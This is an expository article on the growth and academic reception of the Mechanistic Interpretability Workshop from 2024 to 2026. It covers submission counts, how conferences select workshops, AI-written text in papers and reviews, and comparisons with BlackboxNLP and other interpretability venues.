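# The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop as evidence of the field's growth and reception, 2024 to 2026

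## The workshop series and where the field published before it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that examines the internals of neural networks to try to explain how they produce their outputs. Researchers study a network's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and its activations, which are the numbers it computes for each input. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop is a one-day meeting for this research that has run three times, each time as part of a large machine learning conference. It was held at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna in 2024, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) in San Diego in 2025, and ICML in Seoul in 2026. Submissions rose from 143 at the first workshop to 801 at the third.

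Those numbers may be evidence that academia now accepts a field that developed on blogs and forums. How strongly they support that conclusion depends partly on how the field's researchers published before 2024, and partly on how conferences choose workshops and workshop organisers choose papers.

### An example: completing "ABABA"

A language model that receives the text "ABABA" can predict that "B" comes next. Testing the model from outside can show that it handles such patterns, but a mechanistic explanation has to identify the components responsible. Here they are attention heads, which let a model draw on earlier positions in a text while it processes the current one. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field and its vocabulary, some heads search for an earlier "A" in combination with others that attend to whatever came directly after it. That was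 "B", so the model predicts "B" again. Researchers call these components induction heads.

This is a causal claim, and researchers can test it because they can alter a network's components in ways that nobody can alter a human brain. If the induction heads produce the "B", disabling them should disrupt the prediction.

Even this showcase explains only part of the behaviour. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that a full account of the path from input to output would also have to cover how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern of two tokens (the units of text a model works with), and how it gets from attending to the earlier "B" to predicting a new one. Researchers disagree about how much of this path an explanation must cover to be called "mechanistic", and many now use the word for any inspection of a model's internals.

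### From Distill to the forums

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of posts by OpenAI researchers on the website Distill between March 2020 and April 2021. The thread was about networks that process images. Interpretability work on these networks then relied mostly on saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to a network's decision, and a growing number of papers questioned whether those highlights could be trusted. Olah has confirmed that he wanted a name to set his group's work apart from saliency methods.

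Several of the people involved then moved to the AI company Anthropic and started a second series, the Transformer Circuits thread, which studied language instead of images. The transformer is the network design behind most language models. When the thread opened in 2021, Elhage and colleagues gave the first explicit definition of the field. They compared it to a programmer trying to reconstruct readable source code from an unreadable compiled program.

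The approach was new in computer vision but much less so in language, where researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been studying the internals of language models since about 2016. They had peer-reviewed places to publish, mainly the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), but the newcomers from mechanistic interpretability mostly did not use them. Until the middle of 2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, most mechanistic interpretability research circulated on blogs and on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two discussion sites popular with people who worry about risks from advanced AI. The rest was shared in Discord and Slack channels or at invitation-only meetings, including one at MIT in 2023. Researchers seldom posted their findings even to preprint servers, where most machine learning papers first appear.

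Many people entered mechanistic interpretability from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning altogether, because they believed that language models might pose an existential risk and that understanding the models better could reduce it. A few concluded that publishing was dangerous. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) for the argument that published interpretability findings would help developers build more capable and therefore more dangerous systems. Others in the same circles called for more contact with academics.

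It is hard to tell how many people the danger argument influenced, since Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute it only to "some members" of the community. It also doesn't fit well with posting on LessWrong, where anyone can read the work. Mundane reasons probably mattered more. The people these researchers wanted to reach were already on the forums. NLP researchers were not, and the newcomers may have taken their absence for a lack of interest, but many NLP researchers didn't know the other community existed. The ACL's preprint policy, which it relaxed in 2024, also discouraged some people from submitting to its venues.

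By 2023 this pattern had begun to change. Saphra and Wiegreffe list papers by Neel Nanda and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues among the community's early conference papers. Nanda's group studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. Wang's group worked out how a language model carries out one particular behaviour. These authors and those who followed them published mostly at general machine learning conferences and far less at specialised NLP venues. Saphra and Wiegreffe are not neutral about that choice, since both have worked on the NLP side since the 2010s, but Nanda conceded the same point at a panel in 2023.

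### What a conference workshop is

A large machine learning conference runs its own peer-reviewed programme, called the main track, and sets aside a day or two for workshops. For the main track of its 2026 meeting, ICML asked for original and rigorous research of up to eight pages. Review was double-blind, so authors and reviewers did not know each other's identities. Accepted papers would appear in the conference proceedings, where they count as formal publications.

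In ICML's call for 2026 workshop proposals, the chairs describe workshops as an informal forum for emerging questions and ask for topics that focus more on new ideas and open problems than the main conference does. The conference provides a room, some equipment and five free registrations. The organisers do nearly everything else, including finding speakers, writing a call for papers and recruiting reviewers.

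There are two rounds of selection, and only the second concerns research papers. In the first, the conference picks its workshops. For ICML 2026, Neu and Paquette did this without outside reviewers. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026) reports that they received 247 proposals, up from about 150 a year earlier, and had space for 44. One of them read each proposal and rejected it if it had a visible flaw, such as unconfirmed speakers, an unworkable timetable or a topic with no clear relevance to ICML's audience. About 70 remained. Neu and Paquette were confident that all of these would have made great workshops, so they grouped them by topic, read them again and discussed them on video calls. They admit that their personal taste as scientists influenced the final list.

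Mechanistic interpretability was on it, in a year when fewer than one proposal in five succeeded. According to the call, a first or second workshop on a theme also stood a better chance than a long-running series. This put a third edition at some disadvantage, although it was only the second at ICML and the chairs say they decided such cases one by one. Its acceptance is reasonable evidence that two well-placed scientists expected the subject to draw a crowd and trusted the organisers to run the day. It is little guide to their view of the field's results, because they were judging two-page plans for an event, which applicants were cautioned in the call is different from reviewing papers.

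The workshop's organisers ran the second round. For the first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024), they took short papers of four pages and long papers of eight. Review was double-blind, as in the main track. Reviewers judged papers on originality, technical strength and relevance to the workshop's topics, and did not have to read the appendices. Authors received decisions 25 days after the deadline. The organisers also invited work that a main track rarely has much room for: software, datasets, coding tutorials, rigorous negative results, and clear write-ups of ideas that others had explained badly.

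The reviewers come largely from within the field. Before the San Diego edition, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) asked people who had already written a mechanistic interpretability paper to help review submissions. This is sensible, since they know the methods, but it means that acceptance shows the approval of fellow specialists rather than of machine learning researchers at large.

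The workshop is non-archival. Philosophy Meets Machine Learning (2026), another ICML workshop, defines this as having no official proceedings and allowing authors to submit the same work to other venues afterwards or at the same time. An author therefore gives up almost nothing by submitting, and can get comments on a draft at the workshop in July before sending it to a conference or journal.

The mechanistic interpretability organisers have loosened their submission rules. In 2024 they accepted papers that were under review elsewhere but refused any that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already published or accepted. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), they expressly welcomed papers that the ICML main conference had already accepted, along with papers under review at NeurIPS and unpublished work. Acceptance at the 2026 workshop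 in Seoul therefore does not by itself show whether a paper had passed main-track review or was an early draft that only a couple of volunteers had read. The change also widened the pool of eligible papers, independently of any growth in the field.

### Vienna, San Diego, Seoul

The first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop took place on 27 July 2024 at the Messe Wien exhibition centre in Vienna. Its organisers thought the field had made rapid progress in the previous two years, but that much of the work was still split between what they called on the workshop's site "relatively separate threads of work in industry and academia", each with slightly different notation and terminology. They wanted to bring the two groups together to discuss recent progress and settle what the field should aim for.

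The organisers' list of discussion topics gives some idea of the problem with terminology. One entry covers activation patching, in which a researcher inserts activations from one run of a network into another and watches how the output changes. The same entry lists interchange interventions, causal tracing, path patching, patchscopes and causal scrubbing. These techniques are related but not identical, and a newcomer would have had trouble telling which names marked real differences.

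In the same list, the organisers addressed the complaint that the field's researchers pick toy tasks on which their methods look good. They asked for cases where mechanistic interpretability beats strong rival methods in a "fair fight" on a real task, such as stopping jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training). So from the start, they treated the field's usefulness as an open question and wanted it debated before an academic audience.

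Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher and one of the organisers, announced the event as the first academic workshop on the subject. He called it "a lagging indicator of mech interp gaining legitimacy as an academic field", meaning that academics had begun to take the field seriously before the workshop made this visible. The order of events fits, since the first conference papers came before the workshop. Still, Nanda was promoting his own event and asking people to send in papers. If the 2024 chairs chose workshops in roughly the way Neu and Paquette did, their decision shows that the topic interested people who run conferences. Showing that the wider discipline saw the field as legitimate would take other evidence.

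The second edition took place more than sixteen months later, on Sunday 7 December 2025, at the San Diego Convention Centre. The organisers had first announced a different day, but NeurIPS moved the event, and they sent subscribers a correction in September (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025). NeurIPS's schedule also lists the workshop on that Sunday.

By 2025 the workshop's stated purpose was more general. On the site of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025), the organisers begin with the gap between what neural networks can do and how well anyone understands them, which makes it harder to predict a model's behaviour or detect deception by it. They aimed to gather the community's various perspectives, build common understanding and chart future directions. They no longer mention separate threads, and instead describe a field with sizable communities in academia, industry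 and independent research, as well as its own start-ups. The call for papers from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) was also broad, open to any submission that made a convincing case for advancing "our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them".

The third edition followed seven months later in Seoul, almost certainly on Friday 10 July 2026. ICML's schedule lists it on that date in Hall C from 8 am to 5 pm, and a different workshop, AI4Science (2026), occupied the hall during the same hours on 11 July. BIFOLD (2026), a Berlin research institute with a paper at the workshop, listed it under 11 July. In April, the organisers knew only that it would fall on one of those two days.

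Lee and Arcuschin Moreno say in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, the abstract for the Seoul event, that they designed the programme around a debate between "pragmatic and ambitious approaches". Pragmatic researchers want methods that help with present tasks, even if much of the network remains unexplained. Ambitious researchers still hope to reverse-engineer whole networks in depth, which is closer to what Elhage and colleagues had in mind in 2021. The Seoul debate was about the field's purpose, whereas the Vienna organisers two years earlier had worried that industry and academia were working separately, with slightly different notation and terminology.

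## What the counts of papers and people show

Submissions to the workshop more than doubled from each edition to the next. Figures for acceptances and attendance are patchier.

| Edition | Submission deadline | Submissions | Accepted papers | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna, 2024 | 29 May 2024 | 143 | 93 | no figure |
| San Diego, 2025 | 22 August 2025 | 320 | no figure | over 600 |
| Seoul, 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 801 | about 200 in person, plus virtual posters | no figure |

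The submission totals come from the programme chairs who ran the reviewing for Seoul, and the figure of 93 acceptances comes from the workshop's 2024 website. The only attendance figure, 600 for San Diego, comes from Lee and Arcuschin Moreno. They gave it when proposing the Seoul edition to ICML, so they had an incentive to present San Diego as a success. The figure is probably an estimate. Anyone with a ticket for ICML's workshops could attend in Vienna, and if San Diego worked the same way, the organisers had no list of attendees to count. An audience of 600 suggests a lot of interest, but without a comparable figure for Vienna or Seoul it isn't evidence of growth.

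### Growth per year

The raw multiples are misleading because the editions were unevenly spaced. Authors write for a deadline, so the time between deadlines is the fairest basis for a yearly rate. The yearly rate is the ratio of the two submission counts, raised to the power of 365 divided by the number of days between deadlines. Submissions grew 2.2-fold in the 450 days between the first two deadlines, or about 1.9-fold a year. They grew 2.5-fold over the next 259 days, or about 3.6-fold a year. Using event dates instead would raise the second rate to 4.7-fold, because San Diego had an unusually early deadline. Over the whole period, submissions grew about 2.4-fold a year.

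Three data points are weak evidence that growth accelerated. The first edition may also have been artificially small, because the organisers opened submissions only 17 days before the deadline, while the 2026 call came out a month ahead. But a low starting point would raise only the first growth rate, so it can't explain why the second was higher.

The main tracks of the big conferences also grew, but much more slowly. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), main-track submissions there rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. That averages 18% a year, though growth may have been faster towards the end. ICML received 23,918 submissions in 2026, according to Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* (2026), a news item about an accepted paper. The workshop's submissions equalled 1.5% of the main track's at NeurIPS in San Diego and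 3.3% at ICML in Seoul. The workshop therefore more than doubled relative to its host in seven months, and the two conferences are close enough in size and subject for the comparison to be meaningful.

Small, young venues can grow quickly even when interest in their subject isn't growing unusually fast. NeurIPS has a track for position papers, which argue for a viewpoint instead of reporting new results. NeurIPS (2026) tested 536 submissions to this track from 2025 and 971 from 2026 for AI-written text. If those were all the submissions, the track grew 1.8-fold in a year, about as fast as the workshop grew between its first two editions. Only the workshop's latest jump looks exceptional by this standard. The workshop's chairs point out that two more doublings would bring it to about 3,200 submissions, roughly what the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) received in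 2022.

### Two acceptance rates for 2026

The organisers of the Vienna workshop accepted 93 of 143 submitted papers, or 65%. In June 2026, people posting online said the acceptance rate for the Seoul workshop was below 25%, but someone replied that it was 44%.

The 25% and 44% acceptance rates can both be right. ICML allotted the workshop roughly 200 poster places, enough for 25% of the 801 submissions. The chairs did not want to reject good papers for lack of room, so if area chairs (the senior reviewers who weigh up each paper's reviews) judged that a paper met the workshop's standard but no place was left, the workshop accepted it as a virtual poster. A 44% rate would mean about 350 acceptances, some 150 of them virtual. This fits the chairs' account well, but the 44% comes from a single reply, not a count of the final list, so it is probable rather than settled. On this reading, about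 25% of submissions got a poster place in Seoul and 44% were accepted in total.

The workshop had become harder to get into in person, but it had not become as selective as NeurIPS. The size of the room in Seoul determined the lower figure, 25%. The NeurIPS main track accepted a similar share of its submissions in 2025, 24.52%, but NeurIPS says space played a negligible role, and the chairs ended up with fewer papers than the venue could hold.

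If the 44% acceptance rate is correct, the number of accepted papers nearly quadrupled in two years, from 93 to about 350. It nearly doubled each year, growing somewhat more slowly than submissions. Accepted papers are a better measure of the field's output than submissions because someone had at least judged each one worth presenting, though what the chairs found in the reviews makes it less certain how careful those judgments were.

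### How the chairs measured AI writing

The 2026 chairs specialise in mechanistic interpretability, but they often could not tell what an abstract was claiming even after reading it three times. Reviewers complained about having to spend time on papers that had apparently taken little time to produce. The chairs therefore ran the submissions and reviews through Pangram, commercial software that estimates whether a passage reads as AI-written. They closely followed the method NeurIPS had used on its position papers, with the same software version (3.3.2) and thresholds.

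Pangram splits a paper into chunks, by default of about 250 to 350 words, and gives each a probability of containing AI-generated text. It flags chunks with a probability above 0.75, and the paper's score is the percentage of chunks flagged. NeurIPS cautions that a paper can score 100% without a machine having written every word, because each chunk needs only enough machine-like writing to cross the threshold.

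The detector, Pangram, seems to rarely flag human writing as AI-generated. NeurIPS cites audits that put Pangram's false positive rate below 0.1%, and ran its own check on 159 papers from a 2022 conference that predated ChatGPT. Pangram flagged less than half the text in each paper. The NeurIPS chairs also took ten 100-word passages from those papers and had a language model rework them in various ways. Pangram did not flag passages that the model had only proofread or lightly copy-edited, but it did flag those the model had written from a one-sentence plan. A test of ten passages can reveal a badly broken detector, but it is too small to measure low error rates.

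Chunk size matters more. With the default chunks, 42.7% of the 2026 position papers scored 90% or higher. When the NeurIPS chairs cut the same papers into chunks of about 100 words, only 12.7% did. This is partly because a long chunk can mix human and machine writing, but the detector also misses more machine writing when chunks are shorter. Ten papers generated by ChatGPT scored 100% with the default chunks and averaged 91% with the shorter ones. The absolute share of "AI-generated" papers at any venue is therefore not very reliable. Comparisons between years, or between accepted and rejected papers, are safer if the chunk size stays the same.

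Pangram also measures only writing style. A researcher who did careful experiments and then had a chatbot improve the draft's English could get a high score, while one who let an AI agent choose the question and run all the experiments, then wrote up the results by hand, would get a low one. The workshop's chairs acknowledge that the scores do not show how authors used AI in the rest of their research. Pangram's chief executive gave the chairs the credits to run the analysis, but the results do not depend on trusting the company's claims.

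### Papers, reviews and AI text

Machine-like writing became more common at the workshop over its three editions, as it did elsewhere. In samples from the NeurIPS evaluations and datasets track, the share of papers with at least half their text flagged as machine-like rose from 5.6% in 2025 to 43.7% in 2026.

More than 90% of spotlights, the papers that the workshop's organisers singled out for quality, had under a quarter of their chunks flagged as AI text. Rejected papers had far more AI text, as did papers that the chairs desk-rejected, or turned down before review. The remaining groups fell in between, and those with worse outcomes had more flagged text.

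This pattern is partly circular for the desk rejections, because the chairs had used Pangram to pick out suspicious abstracts. They also ran an automated check for invented references. One chair then looked at every paper that either check had flagged, and they rejected only those with an incomprehensible abstract or egregiously fabricated citations. They removed 59 of the 801 submissions, about 7%. This screening doesn't explain the difference between the spotlights and the papers that reviewers rejected. People who let a model write their papers may also tend to do weaker research, or reviewers may recognise the style and mark it down. The scores can't separate these explanations, and both are probably true to some extent.

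The chairs wanted to print some of the worst abstracts so that readers could judge for themselves. Nearly all the authors they asked refused.

Reviewers were using AI as well. In 2024 almost every review read as human-written. By 2026 half had at least one flagged chunk, and Pangram flagged the whole text of 17%. Reviews are often only a few chunks long, so these scores are cruder than those for papers. The share was similar at ICLR's 2026 conference, where Pangram classed 21% of reviews, or 15,899, as fully AI-generated. Pangram used a different model for that analysis, so the two percentages are only roughly comparable.

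Heavily AI-generated papers received a mean recommendation of 3.82 from AI-generated reviews, against 3.08 from human-written reviews. The chairs limited this comparison to papers with at least three quarters of their chunks clearly of one kind, AI-generated or human-written, and to reviews whose chunks were all of one kind.

To check whether the AI-generated reviews had gone to better papers, the chairs compared scores within each of 24 heavily AI-generated papers that had received at least one review of each kind. The gap grew to 1.38 points, and the AI-generated reviews also had higher scores on all four component ratings.

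Twenty-four papers is a small sample, but a difference of that size on the same papers is hard to dismiss. Its cause is less clear, because the comparison controls for the paper but not the reviewer. A chatbot may favour prose like its own or review every paper generously. Reviewers who delegate to a chatbot may also be people who would have approved the paper anyway. Any of these would help a weak paper get accepted.

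Some of the 2026 papers were accepted partly on the basis of reviewing done by a language model, so their acceptance is weaker evidence that fellow specialists approved of them. Reviewing still worked to a degree, since papers with a lot of AI text were accepted much less often than those that read as human-written.

### What the chairs propose

The chairs do not want researchers to stop using AI. They think it speeds up experiments, catches errors and helps people whose first language is not English. They believe authors should know what is in their papers and be able to defend it.

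To encourage this, they suggest that venues publish the authors' names for every submission, including rejected ones, once double-blind review is over. Most venues don't make rejected papers public, so a bad submission has no consequences for its author. Venues could also publish the reviews and the results of automated checks, such as AI-text scores and suspected fake references. People who repeatedly submitted large amounts of poor work would then become known for it.

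ICLR already publishes the names and reviews for rejected and withdrawn papers, yet Pangram still found several hundred fully AI-generated papers among ICLR's 2026 submissions. There might have been more without the policy, but exposure does not deter everyone. It should deter established researchers, who have a reputation to protect, more than a newcomer submitting alone. Publishing AI-text scores would also embarrass authors for their style, including the non-native English speakers whose use of AI the chairs defend.

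Other venues have tried stricter measures. The position paper track at NeurIPS required authors to write the final text substantially themselves. In 2026 it desk-rejected 178 submissions for breaking this rule and requested evidence of compliance, such as a version history, for 123 more. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, where single-author papers increased 13-fold in one year, is introducing quotas. A researcher may submit two papers a year if all are solo, or nine if each has eight co-authors. Active reviewers and editors get double the allowance.

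In 2026, about 19% of the workshop's 801 submissions, or some 150 papers, came from people who were first author on more than one. The most prolific was first author on six. A limit of one first-author paper per person would have removed between 75 and 125 submissions, and the total would still have more than doubled since the San Diego workshop.

### What drove the growth

At least three things could have raised the count: more people doing the research, AI tools that make papers easier to write, and looser rules about which papers could enter. The chairs suspect that the first two both matter and do not try to separate their effects, but their figures allow rough limits on those effects.

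If AI has increased submissions by making papers easier to write, the effect should be clearest in single-author papers, which the chairs found contain more AI text than average. These rose from 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026, or from about 13 papers to about 190, and the increase accounts for roughly 27% of the total growth. However, some of it was likely as the workshop grew. Had solo papers stayed at 9% of submissions, with the number of other papers unchanged, the 2026 workshop would have received about 670 submissions instead of 801, so the shift towards solo work explains only a fifth of the growth. Papers with two or more authors went from about 130 to about 610, a 4.7-fold increase in under two years.

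The growth also didn't come mostly from the same people submitting more. Papers by first authors with more than one submission rose from 6% to 19% of the total. Many of these are probably solo papers too, so the effects of repeat authors and solo papers can't be added together. The other 81% each had a different first author. Counting each repeat author once, about 700 people led a submission in 2026, compared with fewer than 140 in 2024.

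This fivefold rise in the number of people is the best evidence in the chairs' data that the field itself has grown, but AI could still have played a large role. Agents that can write code and run experiments have let people with little training produce something that looks like an interpretability paper, and have helped competent researchers finish more real ones. Both effects would appear in the count as new first authors. Teams use these tools too, so AI's contribution is not limited to the solo papers.

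The effect of the change in entry rules is harder to estimate. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop allowed papers under review elsewhere from the start, and its 2025 call included those under review at NeurIPS. The range of subjects does not seem to have widened much, since Nanda had already invited work on model internals that was not "traditional" mechanistic interpretability when he announced the first edition in *mechanistic interpretability workshop happening at icml 2024* (2024). The main change in 2026 was therefore that the workshop also allowed papers already accepted to ICML's main track. It is unknown how many of the 801 were such papers. They had passed a stricter review and were presumably better than average, so they may have increased the number of spotlights proportionally more than the total.

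The rule change and the solo papers look more important as explanations of the recent acceleration. At the earlier growth rate of 1.9-fold a year, the workshop would have received about 510 submissions in May 2026, but it received about 290 more. If 9% of the 510 had been solo papers, there would have been about 45. There were about 190, so the surge in solo work could account for half of the excess. ICML papers might account for some of the rest. These estimates are rough and rely on a trend drawn through two points, but they suggest that the number of researchers was already growing steadily before 2026, and that much of the sudden jump on top of that growth had other causes.

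## Who takes part, and how other interpretability venues compare

If academia is taking up mechanistic interpretability, university researchers should be organising and speaking at the workshops as well as submitting papers. The table below sorts the people named on the Vienna and San Diego programmes by employer. Two organisers had both university and company posts and count as university.

| | University | Company | Non-profit or independent | None given |
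|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna organisers, 2024 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Vienna speakers and panellists | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| San Diego organisers, 2025 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| San Diego keynote speakers | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

University researchers were the largest group on both committees, but their share fell from five of seven members in Vienna to six of thirteen in San Diego. Half of the extra places went to non-profits and independent groups. The workshop's list of San Diego organisers includes people from FAR.AI and METR, which research AI safety, and from MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers. Part of the shift came from people changing jobs. Lawrence Chan, for example, helped organise the Vienna workshop as a PhD student at Berkeley and the San Diego workshop as a researcher at METR.

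The academics on the committees were mostly junior. Vienna's committee had two professors, Max Tegmark of MIT and Mor Geva of Tel Aviv University, and neither returned for San Diego. The only professor on the San Diego committee was Martin Wattenberg, who also works at Google DeepMind. The university affiliations therefore show interest among PhD students and postdocs more clearly than among the professors who hire and promote them.

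Neel Nanda has helped to organise all three editions. Google Research's *Google at ICML 2026* (2026) lists him, Stefan Heimersheim and J Rosser as organisers of the Seoul edition. Heimersheim had been at FAR.AI a year earlier. Such company lists can include visitors and people on temporary contracts, so the three may not all have been Google employees.

Companies were more prominent in the keynotes. Their researchers gave four of the six at the first two editions, including two by Chris Olah of Anthropic. The other two were by David Bau of Northeastern University, the only keynote speaker from a university, and Sarah Schwettmann, a co-founder of the non-profit lab Transluce, who spoke in San Diego on *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*. Keynote lists are a poor guide to who does most of the research, because they mainly reflect whom the organisers thought people would come to hear. Olah,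 for example, was an obvious choice because he named the field.

The five prize-winning papers from Vienna are more direct evidence of who does the research. Saarland University's *Top Paper Prize at the ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2024) reports that the second prize went to Xinting Huang, Madhur Panwar, Navin Goyal and Michael Hahn for a method of reading information from a network's activations. Even a full count of the winners' employers would cover only five of the 93 accepted papers, and judges picked those five for quality, so it would show at most that academics could win, not what share of the field they made up.

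Three of the five prizes, counting honourable mentions, went to papers that questioned or tested the field's own methods. According to the workshop, the third prize went to a paper that tested whether circuits, the small parts of a network supposed to carry out particular tasks, really do so. One honourable mention was about problems with a standard way of identifying causes inside networks. Another was about how to measure progress in dictionary learning, which tries to break a network's activations down into interpretable features.

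### BlackboxNLP, the older workshop

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing and interpreting neural networks for language, has met every year since 2018. It started two years before Olah's group publicly introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability". Nanda called the Vienna workshop the first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability, which is true only if BlackboxNLP is considered to cover a different subject.

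According to BlackboxNLP (2026), all but one of the workshop's editions have been part of EMNLP, a large NLP conference, and the ninth was due to be held in Budapest on 28 October 2026. All eight organisers that year worked at universities. None was a full professor, so junior committees are not unique to mechanistic interpretability.

Authors can still publish a paper from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at any other venue, including a main conference. But BlackboxNLP has an archival track, with published proceedings, and authors whose papers are accepted to it must withdraw them from any other venue. BlackboxNLP also accepts non-archival abstracts, which don't have this restriction.

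BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* for 2025 lists 28 full papers, four shared-task papers and 26 non-archival abstracts, 58 in all. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop accepted more than that in its first year, 2024, and has grown since, though some of the difference must come from its easier terms and the larger conferences that host it.

BlackboxNLP also covers a broader range of research. Some of its 2025 papers were recognisably mechanistic, such as an attempt to control a model's addition by changing a few dozen neurons. Others tested language models from the outside, for example on ambiguous plurals or on reasoning about obligation and permission. One explicitly treated groups of chatbots as black boxes and studied how their discussions converged.

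Mechanistic interpretability researchers mostly preferred general machine learning conferences, but they also published at BlackboxNLP. Nanda and colleagues had a paper there in 2023, before the Vienna workshop existed. *Proceedings of the 7th BlackboxNLP Workshop*, edited by Belinkov, Kim and colleagues (2024), contains a paper on how models represent sentiment by Nanda, Atticus Geiger and others. Nanda and Geiger were both Vienna organisers. The volume also contains a paper on Gemma Scope, a large set of interpretability tools that Nanda and colleagues released for Google's Gemma 2 models. *Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop*, edited by Belinkov, Mueller and colleagues (2025), includes a paper on circuit-tracer, free circuit-finding software that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic helped develop.

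### The 2025 contest to locate circuits

In BlackboxNLP's 2025 shared task, teams competed to find the components that produce a behaviour, which is the problem raised by the "ABABA" example. In a shared task, every team works on the same problem and the organisers score the entries in the same way. The 2025 task used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which researchers had released earlier that year to compare the field's methods.

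In the main track, teams had to locate circuits. A typical method scores each connection between components by how much it affects the model's output, then keeps the highest-scoring ones. The resulting circuit should be faithful, meaning that on its own it behaves much like the full model on the task.

Three teams entered eight methods in total, and BlackboxNLP reports notable improvements. One paper used repeated resampling to find connections with consistent scores. It also used integer linear programming to choose the whole set of connections together, rather than greedily choosing them one at a time. Another paper combined several existing methods, for instance by averaging their scores, and the combinations did better than the individual methods.

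A further paper traced complete paths from the model's input to its output. This method recovered the circuit that earlier researchers had found for a much-studied task in GPT-2, an older language model. On that task, replacing a path's effects with those from a different input worked better than deleting them. On a newer model, Qwen2.5, the two techniques did not differ significantly, and the paper called for larger experiments before choosing between them.

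The other track tested methods for finding where a model represents a particular variable in its activations. One team entered, with two methods, and again improved on earlier results. That is a very small turnout for a year in which 320 papers went to the San Diego workshop, and it suggests that little of the field's growth went into comparing methods on common tests. It doesn't necessarily mean that researchers thought the benchmark was bad, since competing on someone else's benchmark takes a lot of work and may bring less credit than a new finding.

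For 2026 the organisers added a contest in checking published results, *The BlackboxNLP 2026 Reproducibility Challenge* (BlackboxNLP, 2026). They asked participants to retest papers against stronger baselines, try them on other models and languages, or remove parts of a method to see which ones matter. One reason was evidence that several standard interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks with random weights. The organisers encouraged negative results, as the Vienna workshop's organisers had.

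### Newer workshops and their overlap

Several other interpretability workshops took place in 2024 and 2025. The table lists one edition of each, with the first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop and BlackboxNLP for comparison.

| Workshop | Edition and host | Accepted work | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop | First, 2024, ICML | 93 papers | Networks' internal workings |
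| BlackboxNLP | Eighth, 2025, EMNLP | 32 archival papers, 26 abstracts | Any analysis of language models |
| New England Mechanistic Interpretability (NEMI) | Second, 2025, no host conference | 75 posters | Same as the first row, for one region |
| Foundation model interventions | 2024, NeurIPS | 33 posters | Changing behaviour by altering internals |
| Actionable Interpretability | 2025, ICML | 89 posters | Practical uses of interpretability |
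| Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision | 2025, CVPR | 30 poster places | Image and video models |

CVPR is the main computer vision conference. COLM, a conference on language models, also hosted the INTERPLAY Workshop in October 2025. The schedule included talks by Sarah Wiegreffe and John Hewitt, both university researchers, and papers that linked models' behaviour to their internals.

Adding these numbers together would make the field look larger than it is, because non-archival workshops allow the same work to be presented more than once. At least four of the 75 posters listed by NEMI (2025), which met at Northeastern University in August, also appear in ICML's programme for Actionable Interpretability, held a month earlier. One is a study by Troitskii and colleagues of what happens inside a reasoning model just before it writes "wait".

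The people overlap even more. Been Kim and Schwettmann spoke at Actionable Interpretability in July 2025 and again at the San Diego workshop in December. NeurIPS lists Geiger as a speaker and panellist at the foundation model interventions workshop, and Nanda as a panellist. Presenters at NEMI included Andrew Lee, an organiser of the San Diego and Seoul workshops, and two members of BlackboxNLP's 2026 committee, Dana Arad and Gabriele Sarti. Most of the newer workshops therefore seem to be extra meeting places for one connected group of researchers, even if each also attracts people from its own specialism.

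BlackboxNLP continued in 2026, but Actionable Interpretability is missing from Neu and Paquette's list of that year's ICML workshops. Its organisers may not have applied.

### What a third acceptance signals

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop was the only one on ICML's 2026 list devoted to interpretability, though a workshop on compositional learning had the word in its subtitle. Its chances of acceptance were probably better than ICML's low overall rate, because Neu and Paquette wanted a varied programme. At least 60 proposals had some version of "agentic AI" in the title and only a handful succeeded, so an established group with a distinct subject must have had better odds than a group proposing a workshop on agents.

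Neu and Paquette also considered whether to give new groups a turn at running workshops on familiar topics. The existing mechanistic interpretability organisers either beat rival proposals on the subject or had little direct competition.

NeurIPS selects workshops differently. For its 2026 meeting, NeurIPS (2026) recruited 353 reviewers, assigned at least two to each proposal, and accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals, or 22%. It also limited committees to eight organisers, so the San Diego team of thirteen would have been too large.

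ICML accepted the workshop twice and NeurIPS once, which is better evidence of the field's reception than any single decision, particularly if different people chose the workshops each year. By 2026 the subject had a secure place at the big machine learning conferences, at least as long as it kept drawing large audiences. But conferences also give space to subjects because they are fashionable, as the 60 proposals on agents show.

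### Tutorials, journals and the forums

Researchers from outside the field have more say when its work appears in a conference's main programme or a journal. Ziyu Yao NLP Lab's *ICML 2025 Tutorial on Mechanistic Interpretability for Language Models* (2025), a lecture for people new to the subject, describes a "Beginner's Roadmap" for researchers who want to use the methods in their own work. A conference has little reason to offer such a tutorial unless it expects demand from non-specialists.

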